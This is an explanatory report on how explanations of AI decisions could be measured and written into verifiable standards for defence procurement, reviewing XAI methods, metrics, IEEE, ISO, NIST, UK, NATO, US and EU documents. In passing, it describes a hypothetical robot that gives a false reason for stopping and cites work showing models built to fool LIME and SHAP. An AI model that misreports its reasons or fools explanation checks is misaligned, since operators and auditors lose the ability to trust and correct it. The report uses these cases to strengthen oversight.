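# Verifiable standards and standardised metrics for explainable AI in security and defence

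## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and what measuring its quality would mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why a system produced a particular output. Engineers built explanation facilities for rule-based expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Interest revived around 2015, after many of the most accurate models had become too complex for anyone to read. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) lists automated machines in defence, intrusion detection in computer networks and credit approval among the high-stakes uses that need explanations.

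High accuracy does not remove the need for explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it sorted 94% of unseen messages correctly. An explanation of one of its decisions showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned from a coincidence in the data.

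The explanation was useful in that case because it accurately described the classifier. If it had listed "church" and "scripture" instead, it would have falsely reassured people, which is worse than giving no explanation. So anyone who demands explanations also needs a way to judge their quality.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation. A linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights show which inputs mattered. A decision tree applies a series of cut-offs. In a mortgage example from Islam and colleagues, a credit score above 748 leads straight to a prediction of "no default", while a lower score leads to a second check, on late payments. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Simple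 models usually sacrifice some accuracy, though, and models of these types are not always easy to interpret. A tree with hundreds of branches is no easier to read than a neural network, and when two inputs rise and fall together, the weights of a regression no longer show which of them mattered.

For models that people cannot interpret directly, researchers use post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training by a separate procedure called an explanation method. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. An analyst looking at an alarm wants a local explanation, while an official deciding whether to accept the system into service probably wants both. The most common form of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. A rationale identifies the important features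 without scoring them. For example, it might pick out the two sentences in a long report that led a model to flag it.

Three attribution methods come up again and again.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of an input by switching parts of it off at random, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a short linear formula to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The user limits how many features the formula can include, and the weights on those features are the explanation.

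SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order of the features. These averages add up exactly to the difference between the model's average output and its output for the input being explained.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts at a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x, adding up along the way how sensitive the output F is to each feature:

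attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here too the attributions have a fixed total, the difference between F(x) and F(x′).

SHAP and Integrated Gradients each come with a proof that they are the only method of a certain kind to satisfy a list of reasonable conditions, yet the two can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and both baselines at 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly, and they concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the proofs cannot decide between the two because each fixes the class of methods and the path from the baseline in advance, a point the paper makes for Integrated Gradients.

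### A worked example: the intrusion detector

A toy intrusion detector gives each network connection a suspicion score. It adds 0.5 for repeated failed logins, 0.3 for an unusual port (the numbered channel a connection uses) and 0.2 for night-time traffic. One connection has all three, so it scores 1.0.

Two explanation methods give different results for this alarm. The first ranks failed logins at the top and the second ranks night-time traffic at the top. Anyone who can see the weights knows that the first is right. A tester who can only feed the detector connections and read the scores can still compare the two explanations by deleting the top-ranked feature of each in turn. The score drops from 1.0 to 0.5 without the failed logins, but only to 0.8 without the night-time traffic. Failed logins therefore affect the score more, as the first explanation's ranking implies.

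This is the idea behind most faithfulness metrics, a metric being a rule that turns an explanation into a score for one quality. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) lists seven earlier studies that compare methods by erasing words in this way. For rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define a score called comprehensiveness:

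comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

where m is the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer, x is the input and r is the rationale. A companion score, sufficiency, tests whether the rationale on its own carries enough signal for the prediction.

If the detector's score is treated as a probability, a rationale that contains only the failed logins has a comprehensiveness of 0.5. Adding the unusual port raises it to 0.8, and listing all three features raises it to a perfect 1.0, even though listing every feature doesn't help the analyst. A standard that rewarded only comprehensiveness would therefore push suppliers towards long explanations.

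Above, deleting a feature meant setting it to "absent". A tester could instead replace it with its average in ordinary traffic, which is closer to what SHAP does. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that each SHAP value is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 60% of connections on this network involve failed logins, 10% use an unusual port and 50% happen at night. The SHAP values are then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the logins, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the port and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the hour, so the port now ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because failed logins contribute most to the score counted from zero, while the port contributes most to the score being higher than usual. A test that does not specify the replacement value can fail a sound explanation or pass an unsound one.

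Real models raise a worse problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe for images. An image with scrambled pixels may look unlike anything the network saw in training, and its score may fall for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data from flaws in the model or in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. The toy detector avoids this problem because it only adds, but a neural network might not if it received a connection with no port.

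### Which qualities to measure

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or descriptive accuracy, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. DeYoung and colleagues had people mark the passages that support each answer, and a model's rationale can match those passages closely even if the model never relied on them. Similarly, an analyst who always suspects failed logins will find an explanation that blames them plausible, whether or not the model used them. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, see the lack of a ground truth as a central obstacle to evaluation. A large neural network usually has no known correct explanation to compare against, unlike the toy detector, which has one at least once the baseline is fixed.

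Stability is how little an explanation changes, either between repeated runs on the same input or between similar inputs. The first kind matters for LIME because it samples at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method was fairly robust to sampling noise, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that sampling makes LIME's explanations uncertain in ways users should not overlook. Neither kind is much evidence of a good explanation on its own, since a method that attributed every alarm to failed logins would be perfectly stable.

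Robustness is how well an explanation holds up when someone tries to distort it. The literature often uses the word for stability as well, but accidental changes and deliberate attacks require different tests. Slack and colleagues have shown that a model can be deliberately built to fool both LIME and SHAP.

Sparsity is how few features a reader has to examine. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader understands the explanation, so it varies between readers. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a machine-learning engineer may cope with a small probability network where a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. Sparsity is often used as a stand-in for comprehensibility because, unlike understanding, features can be counted by a program. However, three features with obscure technical names may be harder to follow than ten familiar ones.

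### Testing with people and without them

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, partly to address how much a stand-in is worth.

The most demanding level is "application-grounded" evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For the detector, duty analysts would sort live alerts with and without explanations, and the evaluator would count missed intrusions and false alarms. Doshi-Velez and Kim also compare the results with how much explanations written by other people help with the same work.

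At the next level, called "human-grounded", people do a simplified task, often one that lay volunteers can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change. An explanation that is appealing but uninformative is less likely to succeed in the last two tasks.

The third level, "functionally-grounded" evaluation, involves no people. The evaluator computes a proxy measure, such as the number of features or the depth of a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks understanding. Deletion tests also involve no people, but this matters less because they measure faithfulness, which is a relation between an explanation and a model.

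Evaluators tend to use the methods lower on this list because they are quicker and cheaper. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) finds that evaluation on real tasks is rare in research on language models because it takes so long and applies to only one use. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule of thumb is that the evaluation should match the claim. A supplier can use computational tests alone to show that explanations are faithful, but has to test them with analysts to show that they help analysts catch more intrusions.

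### From "explainable" to a verifiable standard

In this report, a requirement is a verifiable standard if it has five parts: a property, a measure, a test procedure, a pass mark, and evidence that an outsider can check. This definition is specific to the report and does not come from a standards body. The table applies it to a sentence that a procurement document might contain, and then to a stricter requirement with invented numbers.

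| Part | "The system shall be explainable" | A requirement for the intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Unclear: could be any of the qualities above | Faithfulness of the feature ranking |
| Measure | None | Fall in score after deleting the top-ranked feature, compared with the fall for each other feature |
| Test procedure | None | The evaluator draws 1,000 alerts from traffic the supplier has not seen and sets each deleted feature to "absent" |
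| Pass mark | None | The top-ranked feature causes the largest fall in at least 950 alerts |
| Evidence | None | Alerts, explanations, test code and access to the model, so that a second evaluator can repeat the test |

A supplier could satisfy the first version with almost any bar chart. The second version is designed so that a supplier can fail it. It could still be a poor requirement, because it covers only one quality, ignores everything below the top rank, and does not show whether analysts do better work. Someone would also have to justify the figure of 950.

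### The case for standardised metrics

Supporters of standardised metrics say that buyers could compare products on the same scale, auditors could repeat a test and expect the same result, and suppliers would know before they started what they had to meet. Seth and Sankarapu complain that any explanation is currently acceptable because there is no measure for rejecting it. They argue that reliable metrics would give auditors a reference for judging the quality of explanations and help organisations show that their systems meet legal transparency requirements. Common benchmarks would also make it easier for researchers to compare explanation methods.

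*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), written about the European Union's then-proposed AI Act, says a metric is useful first when a standards body defines the level of explainability it wants, and later when somebody checks whether a given system reaches it. Papers on AI governance in general also argue for standardised metrics. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) gives standardised tools and metrics their own layer because assessments are hard to reproduce without them, and *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) calls for a minimum set of metrics that organisations can report, compare and verify across borders.

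The main worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a metric start to pursue the metric and neglect what it was supposed to measure. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that governing AI through measurement has intensified this old problem. Explanation metrics look vulnerable to it. Seth and Sankarapu describe how a developer can adjust an evaluation's settings until the preferred method scores best, and the choice of replacement value in the detector example is one such setting. Even *TRACE* (2026), which proposes an industry-standard score for explainability governance, leaves open whether an organisation could improve its score without improving its governance.

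These problems are a reason to let the evaluator, rather than the supplier, fix the settings. Metrics are still needed, since a vague requirement is even easier to game. Seth and Sankarapu also take seriously the objection that no single set of metrics could suit both a hospital and a bank. They discuss a compromise in which a common core covers properties such as fidelity and robustness, and each field adds its own tests.

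### What security and defence add

An armed force or security agency would have to add a good deal, starting with the adversary. A bank's customers may try to influence its credit model, but intruders work full-time at studying the systems meant to detect them. Leaked explanations show an intruder which features to avoid, and an intruder who can shape the traffic may also steer the analyst's attention to the wrong feature. Average performance on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence, and robustness becomes a separate requirement.

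Secrecy makes it harder to meet the fifth part of the yardstick, which is that an outsider can check the evidence. Training data, sensor characteristics and sometimes the existence of a system may be classified. An independent evaluator with a security clearance could still check the evidence, but the public and most researchers would have to trust the evaluator's result.

Time pressure changes what counts as a good explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast decisions that must be understood quickly, at a bedside or in a plant's control room, with scientific work that allows hours of study. Military systems can need explanations for both situations. An operator may have seconds to read why a system has labelled a vehicle hostile, while an investigator may later spend weeks on the same decision. Three features might be right for the operator but far too few for the investigator, so a single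 limit on sparsity would not suit both.

How good an explanation must be also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues name terrorism detection as a case in which acting on a prediction in blind faith could be catastrophic, and nobody can reverse a lethal mistake on appeal. A pass mark of 950 alerts in 1,000 may be tolerable for a tool that sorts network traffic, but for one that helps to select targets, the other 50 matter most. Lethal stakes also limit the evidence that anyone can collect, because an evaluator cannot run a controlled trial in which some crews fire on real people with explanations and others without. Evaluators have to use exercises and simulations instead, so the strongest of the three levels of evaluation is hardest to reach for lethal systems.

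## What current standards and defence rules ask of explanations

A standard works as a check on suppliers only if they can fail it, but much of what standards bodies publish on explainable AI is guidance with no mandatory requirements. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) calls a document a "standard" if it sets mandatory requirements and a "guide" if it suggests approaches. Even mandatory requirements bind only suppliers who claim to comply, and no supplier has to make that claim until a law, a contract or a buyer's policy demands it. Defence ministries can demand it, so the civil documents are useful to them as a source of requirements.

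### IEEE 7001: a scale from 0 to 5

IEEE (2022) published its *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7001-2021) in March 2022 and lists it as active. IEEE says the standard provides "measurable, testable levels of transparency", and it comes closer to a verifiable standard than any other civil document discussed here. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) is an insiders' account of how the draft worked, since Alan Winfield chaired the working group.

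The draft standard divides the people who need transparency into five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that anyone could achieve). IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the final standard also has five levels for each group.

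Winfield and colleagues print shortened versions of two of the scales, worded for robots. On the scale for accident investigators, a level 1 robot has a recorder that captures the situation around an accident. At level 2 it also keeps a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements. At level 3 the log follows an existing open or industry format and includes the robot's high-level decisions. At level 4 the log also includes the reasons for those decisions, and at level 5 investigators also get tools for viewing it.

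On the scale for users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. Level 3 is a "why did you just do that?" function, which explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text. This is the level that concerns explanations of single decisions. Level 4 is a "what would you do if ...?" function. The working group left level 5 undefined.

An assessor could check whether a self-driving bomb-disposal robot reaches level 3 by listing the actions it takes on its own, such as stopping, reversing or changing route, and setting up a situation that triggers each one. After each action, she would activate the explanation function and note whether an answer appears and whether it concerns what the robot has just done. The robot reaches level 3 if it passes both checks every time. Two assessors testing the same robot would probably agree, and neither would need to know about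 neural networks.

Suppose the robot stops four metres short of a bag because its battery is overheating, but the screen shows the answer "Obstacle ahead". The robot passes the check because the function is present, yet it breaches the draft, which defines transparency as a transfer of information that is "honest" and relevant to the causes of the action. The assessor cannot tell that the answer is false unless she investigates the cause herself. If the robot also meets level 4 for accident investigators, she can compare the answer with the logged reason. However, the same software may have produced both, so they could agree and both be wrong.

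She would do better to cool the battery and repeat the run. If the robot now drives up to the bag, it was not stopped by an obstacle the first time. This is a physical version of the deletion test from the intrusion detector, and it measures faithfulness. Level 3, as Winfield and colleagues summarise it, does not include this test. They class the draft as a process standard, which specifies the kind of transparency each feature provides and how to check that the feature is present, but leaves the implementation to the designer.

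It is also mostly up to the buyer to decide which levels are good enough. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups, so a robot that came with only a user manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues accept that claiming compliance without further detail would be misleading, and they want suppliers to state the level for each group and give evidence for it. They think the levels a system needs should depend on an assessment of the harm it could do.

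They show how this works with two fictional products. The first, a talking teddy bear, reaches level 2 for everyone except the general public, for whom it reaches level 1 by announcing that it is a robot. The second example is more useful to a buyer because the maker sets the levels before building the product. A maker of hospital cleaning robots specifies level 3 for accident investigators and explains in writing that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. An army could use the scales in the same way and require a supplier to justify in writing why an operator will not be able to get an explanation from a targeting aid on request.

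### The other civil documents

IEEE is preparing a second standard, P2976 (*Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*), that would deal with explainability more directly. It is meant to define what an AI method or system must satisfy "to be recognized as explainable" and to distinguish partially explainable systems from "fully or strongly explainable" ones. The P stands for project, which means a working group has permission to write the standard but has not published it.

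The project, whose earlier title was about clarity and interoperability in the design of AI systems, has changed direction. In October 2025, the committee that vets projects for IEEE's standards arm backed the modified version and an extension to 31 December 2027 (IEEE SA, *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations*, 2025). IEEE dates its approval to 4 November 2025.

A buyer therefore cannot yet cite P2976 in a contract. If the working group delivers what the scope describes, the standard will provide a way to judge whether a system counts as explainable, which IEEE 7001 does not. The scope also allows labels for methods and algorithms as well as finished systems, which looks risky. Decision trees as a class would presumably earn a good label, which would then also apply to an unreadable tree with hundreds of branches.

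IEEE 2894 is a guide, approved in February 2024, that covers types of explanation method, the situations that suit each type, and "performance evaluation of XAI". IEEE (2024) released it that August, describing it as offering "measurable solutions to evaluate AI systems in terms of explainability". The description's examples of what to evaluate are availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy. These are qualities of the AI system, which could have all of them while its explanations were wrong. The guide may contain usable measures, but because it is only a guide, it would be up to the buyer to make them compulsory.

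The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish computing standards jointly, have also chosen to issue guidance. In September 2025 they published a technical specification, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO uses this form when a subject is still developing and agreement on a full international standard is not expected soon. The document mostly lists what users, developers, auditors, regulators and others want from explanations, and the methods that might meet those needs, from error analysis to post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models.

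TS 6254 has a clause of about two pages on evaluating what it terms the "explainability component" of a system, compared with about twenty-five pages on methods. This balance suits a developer choosing a method better than an assessor deciding whether the chosen method worked. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), which announced the British edition, also presents TS 6254 as guidance, and names healthcare, finance and criminal justice as fields where it should help. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), a related document that followed in Europe two months later, is a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system, so its scope is broader than explanations.

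In its report IR 8312, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Individual users should be able to understand these explanations, and the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced its outputs. The system should also operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

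In IR 8312, NIST calls the second and third principles "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy", which correspond to comprehensibility and faithfulness. Separating them is useful because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. IR 8312 is not a rule, however, and NIST introduced the 2020 draft as "intended to stimulate a conversation" about what people should expect of machines that make decisions.

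These bodies define explainability differently. For ISO and IEC, it is the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. The IEEE 7001 draft limits it to what non-experts can access. If only a trained analyst can understand the intrusion detector's explanations, the detector is explainable to analysts in ISO's sense. In the IEEE draft, it is transparent to an expert, which is a different property with its own requirements. A contract that demands "explainability" without citing a definition lets the two sides dispute the term's meaning after delivery.

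### The UK's directive

The UK has the most detailed of the defence rules. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936, covers defence projects that include AI, from human-resources software to weapons. Part 1 is a directive, in which "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice. The current version, 1.1, dates from November 2024, and the ministry has committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

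One of the directive's five ethical principles is "understanding". AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in the means for this. Project teams must identify every group that deals with the system and work out how much each needs to understand. The directive says only that explanations "should" suit each group's needs, which makes their quality a matter of good practice rather than a requirement.

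For reliability, teams must define clear performance targets and demonstrate that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The section on understanding has no equivalent requirement. The ministry's reason is that explaining how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision can be "difficult or impossible", and it concludes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." On this view, a commander can learn from thorough testing how risky the system is overall, even if nobody can explain a particular output.

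Someone who has to walk behind a mine detector has good reason to care more about how many mines it missed in trials than about an explanation of one detection. But trials reveal a model's flaws only if the trial data expose them. An explanation revealed a flaw in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier that testing had not. Overall performance is also of little use to an investigator who has to find out why a system labelled a particular vehicle as hostile.

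Project teams could go further under the current rules. The directive requires them to identify what users need and to write requirements for it "with associated acceptance criteria". It also recommends that every requirement come with information on how testers will demonstrate that it has been met, including meaningful measures of acceptable performance. A team could therefore put a requirement like the one for the intrusion detector into its project documents, with a measure, a test and a pass mark, although nothing in the section on understanding requires this.

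The evidence mostly stays inside the ministry. Each major branch of defence must submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, and large or ethically risky projects should have some independent check. But the ministry declined to provide a "dependability scale", so the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. Where security or intellectual property prevents full visibility, teams should find another way to reach sufficient understanding. The directive's cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools were still in development.

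Part 2 of the guidance should fill in the detail, and the ministry planned to develop it during 2024. According to *Supporting Resources*, an undated page made with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Part 2 is not currently available to the public. Suppliers do have an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as mapping out recommended activities, the evidence each requires, and the routes for escalating problems.

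### NATO and the United States

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for AI in October 2021. Under "explainability and traceability", AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with verification by the alliance or its members. A certification standard would have to turn this principle into requirements that a product can be tested against, and NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has taken on that work. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence said that the standard was still in development and that the outcome would inform later versions of the ministry's own directive.

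The US Department of Defense adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Its "traceable" principle calls for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. Much of this concerns how the system was developed, so a team could document every dataset and design decision without knowing why the system raised a given alarm.

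Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, deals more directly with the operator. Its January 2023 edition requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators" and that keeps them informed of the system's status. It also requires realistic testing of the weapon before it enters service. An evaluator could easily test the interface requirement by having trained operators use the interface and checking what they understood, but the directive does not specify how many of them must understand it correctly.

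Proposals for testing and assurance in the United States also tend to focus on process. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a paper addressed to the Department of Defense, asks developers to make "assurance claims" about a system and support them with evidence, which may range from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports. Developers prepare the claims, establish them and then maintain them while the system is in use. They could claim that operators can tell why the system flagged a vehicle, but somebody would still have to decide what evidence was enough.

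The British, NATO and American texts all use some form of the word "appropriate" to describe the understanding they call for. This is sensible for rules that cover both payroll software and missiles, but it lets whoever runs the project decide how much understanding is enough. The table shows how far each document covers the five parts of a verifiable standard. The row for IEEE 7001 is based on the 2021 draft, and "optional" means that a guide offers material but does not require anyone to use it.

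| Document and status | Property | Measure | Test procedure | Pass mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021: standard, published March 2022, active | Transparency to five groups | Level from 0 to 5 for each group | Check that the required feature is present | Level 1 for one group; the buyer can demand more | Documents and features behind each level |
| IEEE P2976: unpublished project, approval dated November 2025 | Explainability, partial or strong | In preparation | In preparation | In preparation | In preparation |
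| IEEE 2894-2024: guide, released August 2024, active | Explainability, alongside system qualities such as accuracy | Optional | Optional | None binding | None compulsory |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254: guidance, published September 2025 | A given audience's grasp of the system's reasons | Optional | Optional | None binding | None compulsory |
| NIST IR 8312: principles, September 2021 | Four, including accuracy and meaningfulness | None in the principles | None in the principles | None | Evidence or reasons with each output |
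| NATO principle, October 2021 | "Appropriately understandable and transparent" | None | Verification by NATO or members, method open | None | Certification standard in development in November 2024 |
| UK JSP 936 Part 1: directive, version of November 2024 | Appropriate understanding | Left to the project | Left to the project | Left to the project | Auditable, but mainly for the ministry |
| US "traceable" principle (2020) and Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate understanding; an interface that operators readily understand | None | Realistic testing, with no method for explanations | None | Auditable methods and documentation |

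### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 2(3) exempts systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force.

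Many defence products also have civil uses, and whether the Act covers them depends on the word "exclusively". Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage is exempt if the supplier markets it only to armies, for military use, but if the supplier also markets it to police forces, the Act applies and the supplier must comply. If an army lends its exempt system to a civil rescue service, even temporarily, the Act covers that use, and whoever uses the system for the civil purpose is responsible for compliance. If an army buys a civil product and uses it for purely military purposes, the Act does not cover that use. A system covered by the Act is not necessarily high-risk, but several police and border-control uses are on the high-risk list.

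An army that buys a product with both civil and military uses may therefore receive better documentation than it would for a purely military one, because the supplier had to produce it for civil customers. But that documentation will describe civil conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence, which is outside the EU, has a directive that addresses this kind of gap. When the ministry buys a civil robot or autonomous system, its staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and those of military use, and test how far performance drops. The directive also recommends, but does not require, that they pay particular attention to hostile action. The rule covers performance, but the same reasoning applies to explanations, because an explanation method that was faithful on motorway footage may not be faithful on footage of camouflaged vehicles.

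Because the Act excludes purely military systems, no authority under it will check their explanations. Unless national law sets its own requirements, only the buyer can insist on good ones.

### What buyers and assessors say is missing

UK buyers are not well prepared for that role. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) reviewed official guidance and held 15 interviews with government representatives and industry providers between August and October 2025. They studied AI assurance, which means establishing whether a system does what its maker claims and complies with law and ethical principles. Explanations are only a small part of assurance, so the findings apply to them by extension.

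Interviewees credited JSP 936 with "anchoring and orientating" conversations about assurance, but they wanted more detail. Karner and colleagues report that companies that assess AI systems find it especially hard to work out which criteria to use when guidance refers only to broad ideas such as "safety" or "responsible AI". Minimum requirements also differ between uses, and some organisations have not mapped their levels of risk well enough to say how much assurance each use needs.

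Officials who buy AI systems have difficulty stating what they need, and senior decision-makers may not know what evidence they could demand from a supplier. Some interviewees were wary of suppliers' claims about the safety of their products because the suppliers had assessed the products themselves. Yet Karner and colleagues found no independent organisation with the authority to inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security. There is also no certification scheme for assessors, so buyers cannot easily tell which ones are competent. Secrecy slows assessment further, because outside assessors often cannot see the training data or learn how the system will be used.

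Fifteen interviews are a small sample, and the speakers are anonymous. But the complaint about missing criteria is easy to confirm, because the directive contains no measure for explanations.

One official described an arrangement that would supply most of what is missing. The government would set the criteria and thresholds, contractors and outside assessors would test systems against them, and the government would then validate the results using its own tests or a third party's. The police have done something similar for live facial recognition, where the National Physical Laboratory independently tested accuracy and bias. That was easier because people broadly know how to count a facial-recognition system's mistakes. For explanations, the government would have to choose a measure before it could set a threshold.

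Karner and colleagues recommend that other sectors start with high-level requirements and then translate them into "granular benchmarks". British defence has so far published the high-level requirements for explanations.

### Levels or scores

Pass-or-fail thresholds may be more suitable than a numerical score. Winfield and colleagues observe that transparency is not a single physical property like energy consumption, but they still break it down into thresholds that a system either meets or does not. An assessor can check these without choosing a replacement value or drawing a sample, which removes some of the settings that a supplier could adjust. The same thresholds work for a neural network and for a set of hand-written rules. A buyer can also set higher thresholds for a weapon than for a payroll system. This helps address a concern that Karner and colleagues heard from industry, that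 uniform criteria for all AI may miss some risks and needlessly burden harmless uses.

The working group also chose levels that could outlast the technology of the time. It set level 1 at what a well-designed system already offered and made the higher levels more demanding, in some cases relying on research still under way. A score tied to one explanation method could become useless when developers moved to another.

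However, process-based requirements are less objective than they look once they go beyond the presence of a feature. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions in Germany's ExamAI project about certifying machinery with assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case. Participants identified two problems, the lack of objective criteria for acceptability and the existence of several competing guidelines for structuring a case. Auditors would also need expertise in both safety and data science. JSP 936 is open to the same objection, since two risk owners could disagree about whether the same evidence shows "appropriate" understanding.

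Suppliers can also game the levels. A supplier who needs level 3 for users can add a button that always produces a fluent answer, but if it is built the easiest way, its answers may have little connection with how the system decides. Winfield and colleagues' working group had a similar concern when it debated whether a plain log might be better than an explanation, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce bias or error.

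So the reply is convincing for some requirements and weak for others. A yes-or-no check is enough to establish whether a robot keeps a log, whether the log follows a common format and whether an operator can ask for a reason, and a score would add nothing. But a buyer also needs to know how often the reason is true, because no explanation method is likely to be right every time. For the bomb-disposal robot, a buyer could demand level 3 and also require that repeat runs, like the one with the cooled battery, confirm the stated cause in some fixed share of trials. None of the documents in the table includes such a measure, though the European Defence Agency's working group has tried to define one.

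## The measure named by the European Defence Agency's working group

The European Defence Agency, which helps the defence ministries of EU member states cooperate, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in May 2025. The paper covers how European armed forces could specify, buy and test AI systems. One of its annexes gives a measure for explainability, which the British, NATO and American rules do not.

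A working group wrote the paper, mostly as volunteers. Ten of the sixteen named authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Three come from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the agency itself. The group describes its approach as "food for thought" and states that its recommendations do not bind member states. A ministry could still copy the measure into a contract, so it matters whether the measure works.

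### What the property list is for

The working group proposes that buyers carry out a technical risk assessment before the critical design review, the formal check of a detailed design before the system is built. The assessors link each risk to one or more properties from the list, such as accuracy or explainability, and choose a metric for each property. Designers then add safeguards, and during trials the metrics measure how well the safeguards work. Military staff use the results to decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. The same properties apply as long as the system is in service.

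Suppose the risk is that operators cannot tell why a drone's target-recognition system flagged a vehicle, and the safeguard is a short written explanation on the screen. Evaluators would measure explainability with and without the text. If a false explanation scored highly on the metric, the trial would indicate a reduced risk even though the safeguard had made things worse.

Buyers can already use some entries in the European Defence Agency's properties annex to reject a system that falls short of their requirements. Availability, for example, is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. A system that runs for an average of 98 hours before failing and takes an average of 2 hours to recover has an availability of 0.98, so a buyer who needs 0.99 can reject it.

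Many other entries are much less developed. Fifteen have "None" under metrics, including predictability, usability and observability (how well someone can infer a system's internal state from its outputs). All three affect whether an operator can understand a system. For transparency, the working group lists five factors to consider when calculating a score, such as documentation and the model's interpretability, but gives no rule for combining them.

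The entry for interpretability refers readers to "LIME and COVAR methods". LIME produces explanations but does not measure their quality, which an assessor needs to judge. A supplier could therefore run LIME on every alert and claim to have followed the entry, whether or not the explanations were faithful. The working group neither explains COVAR nor cites a source for it.

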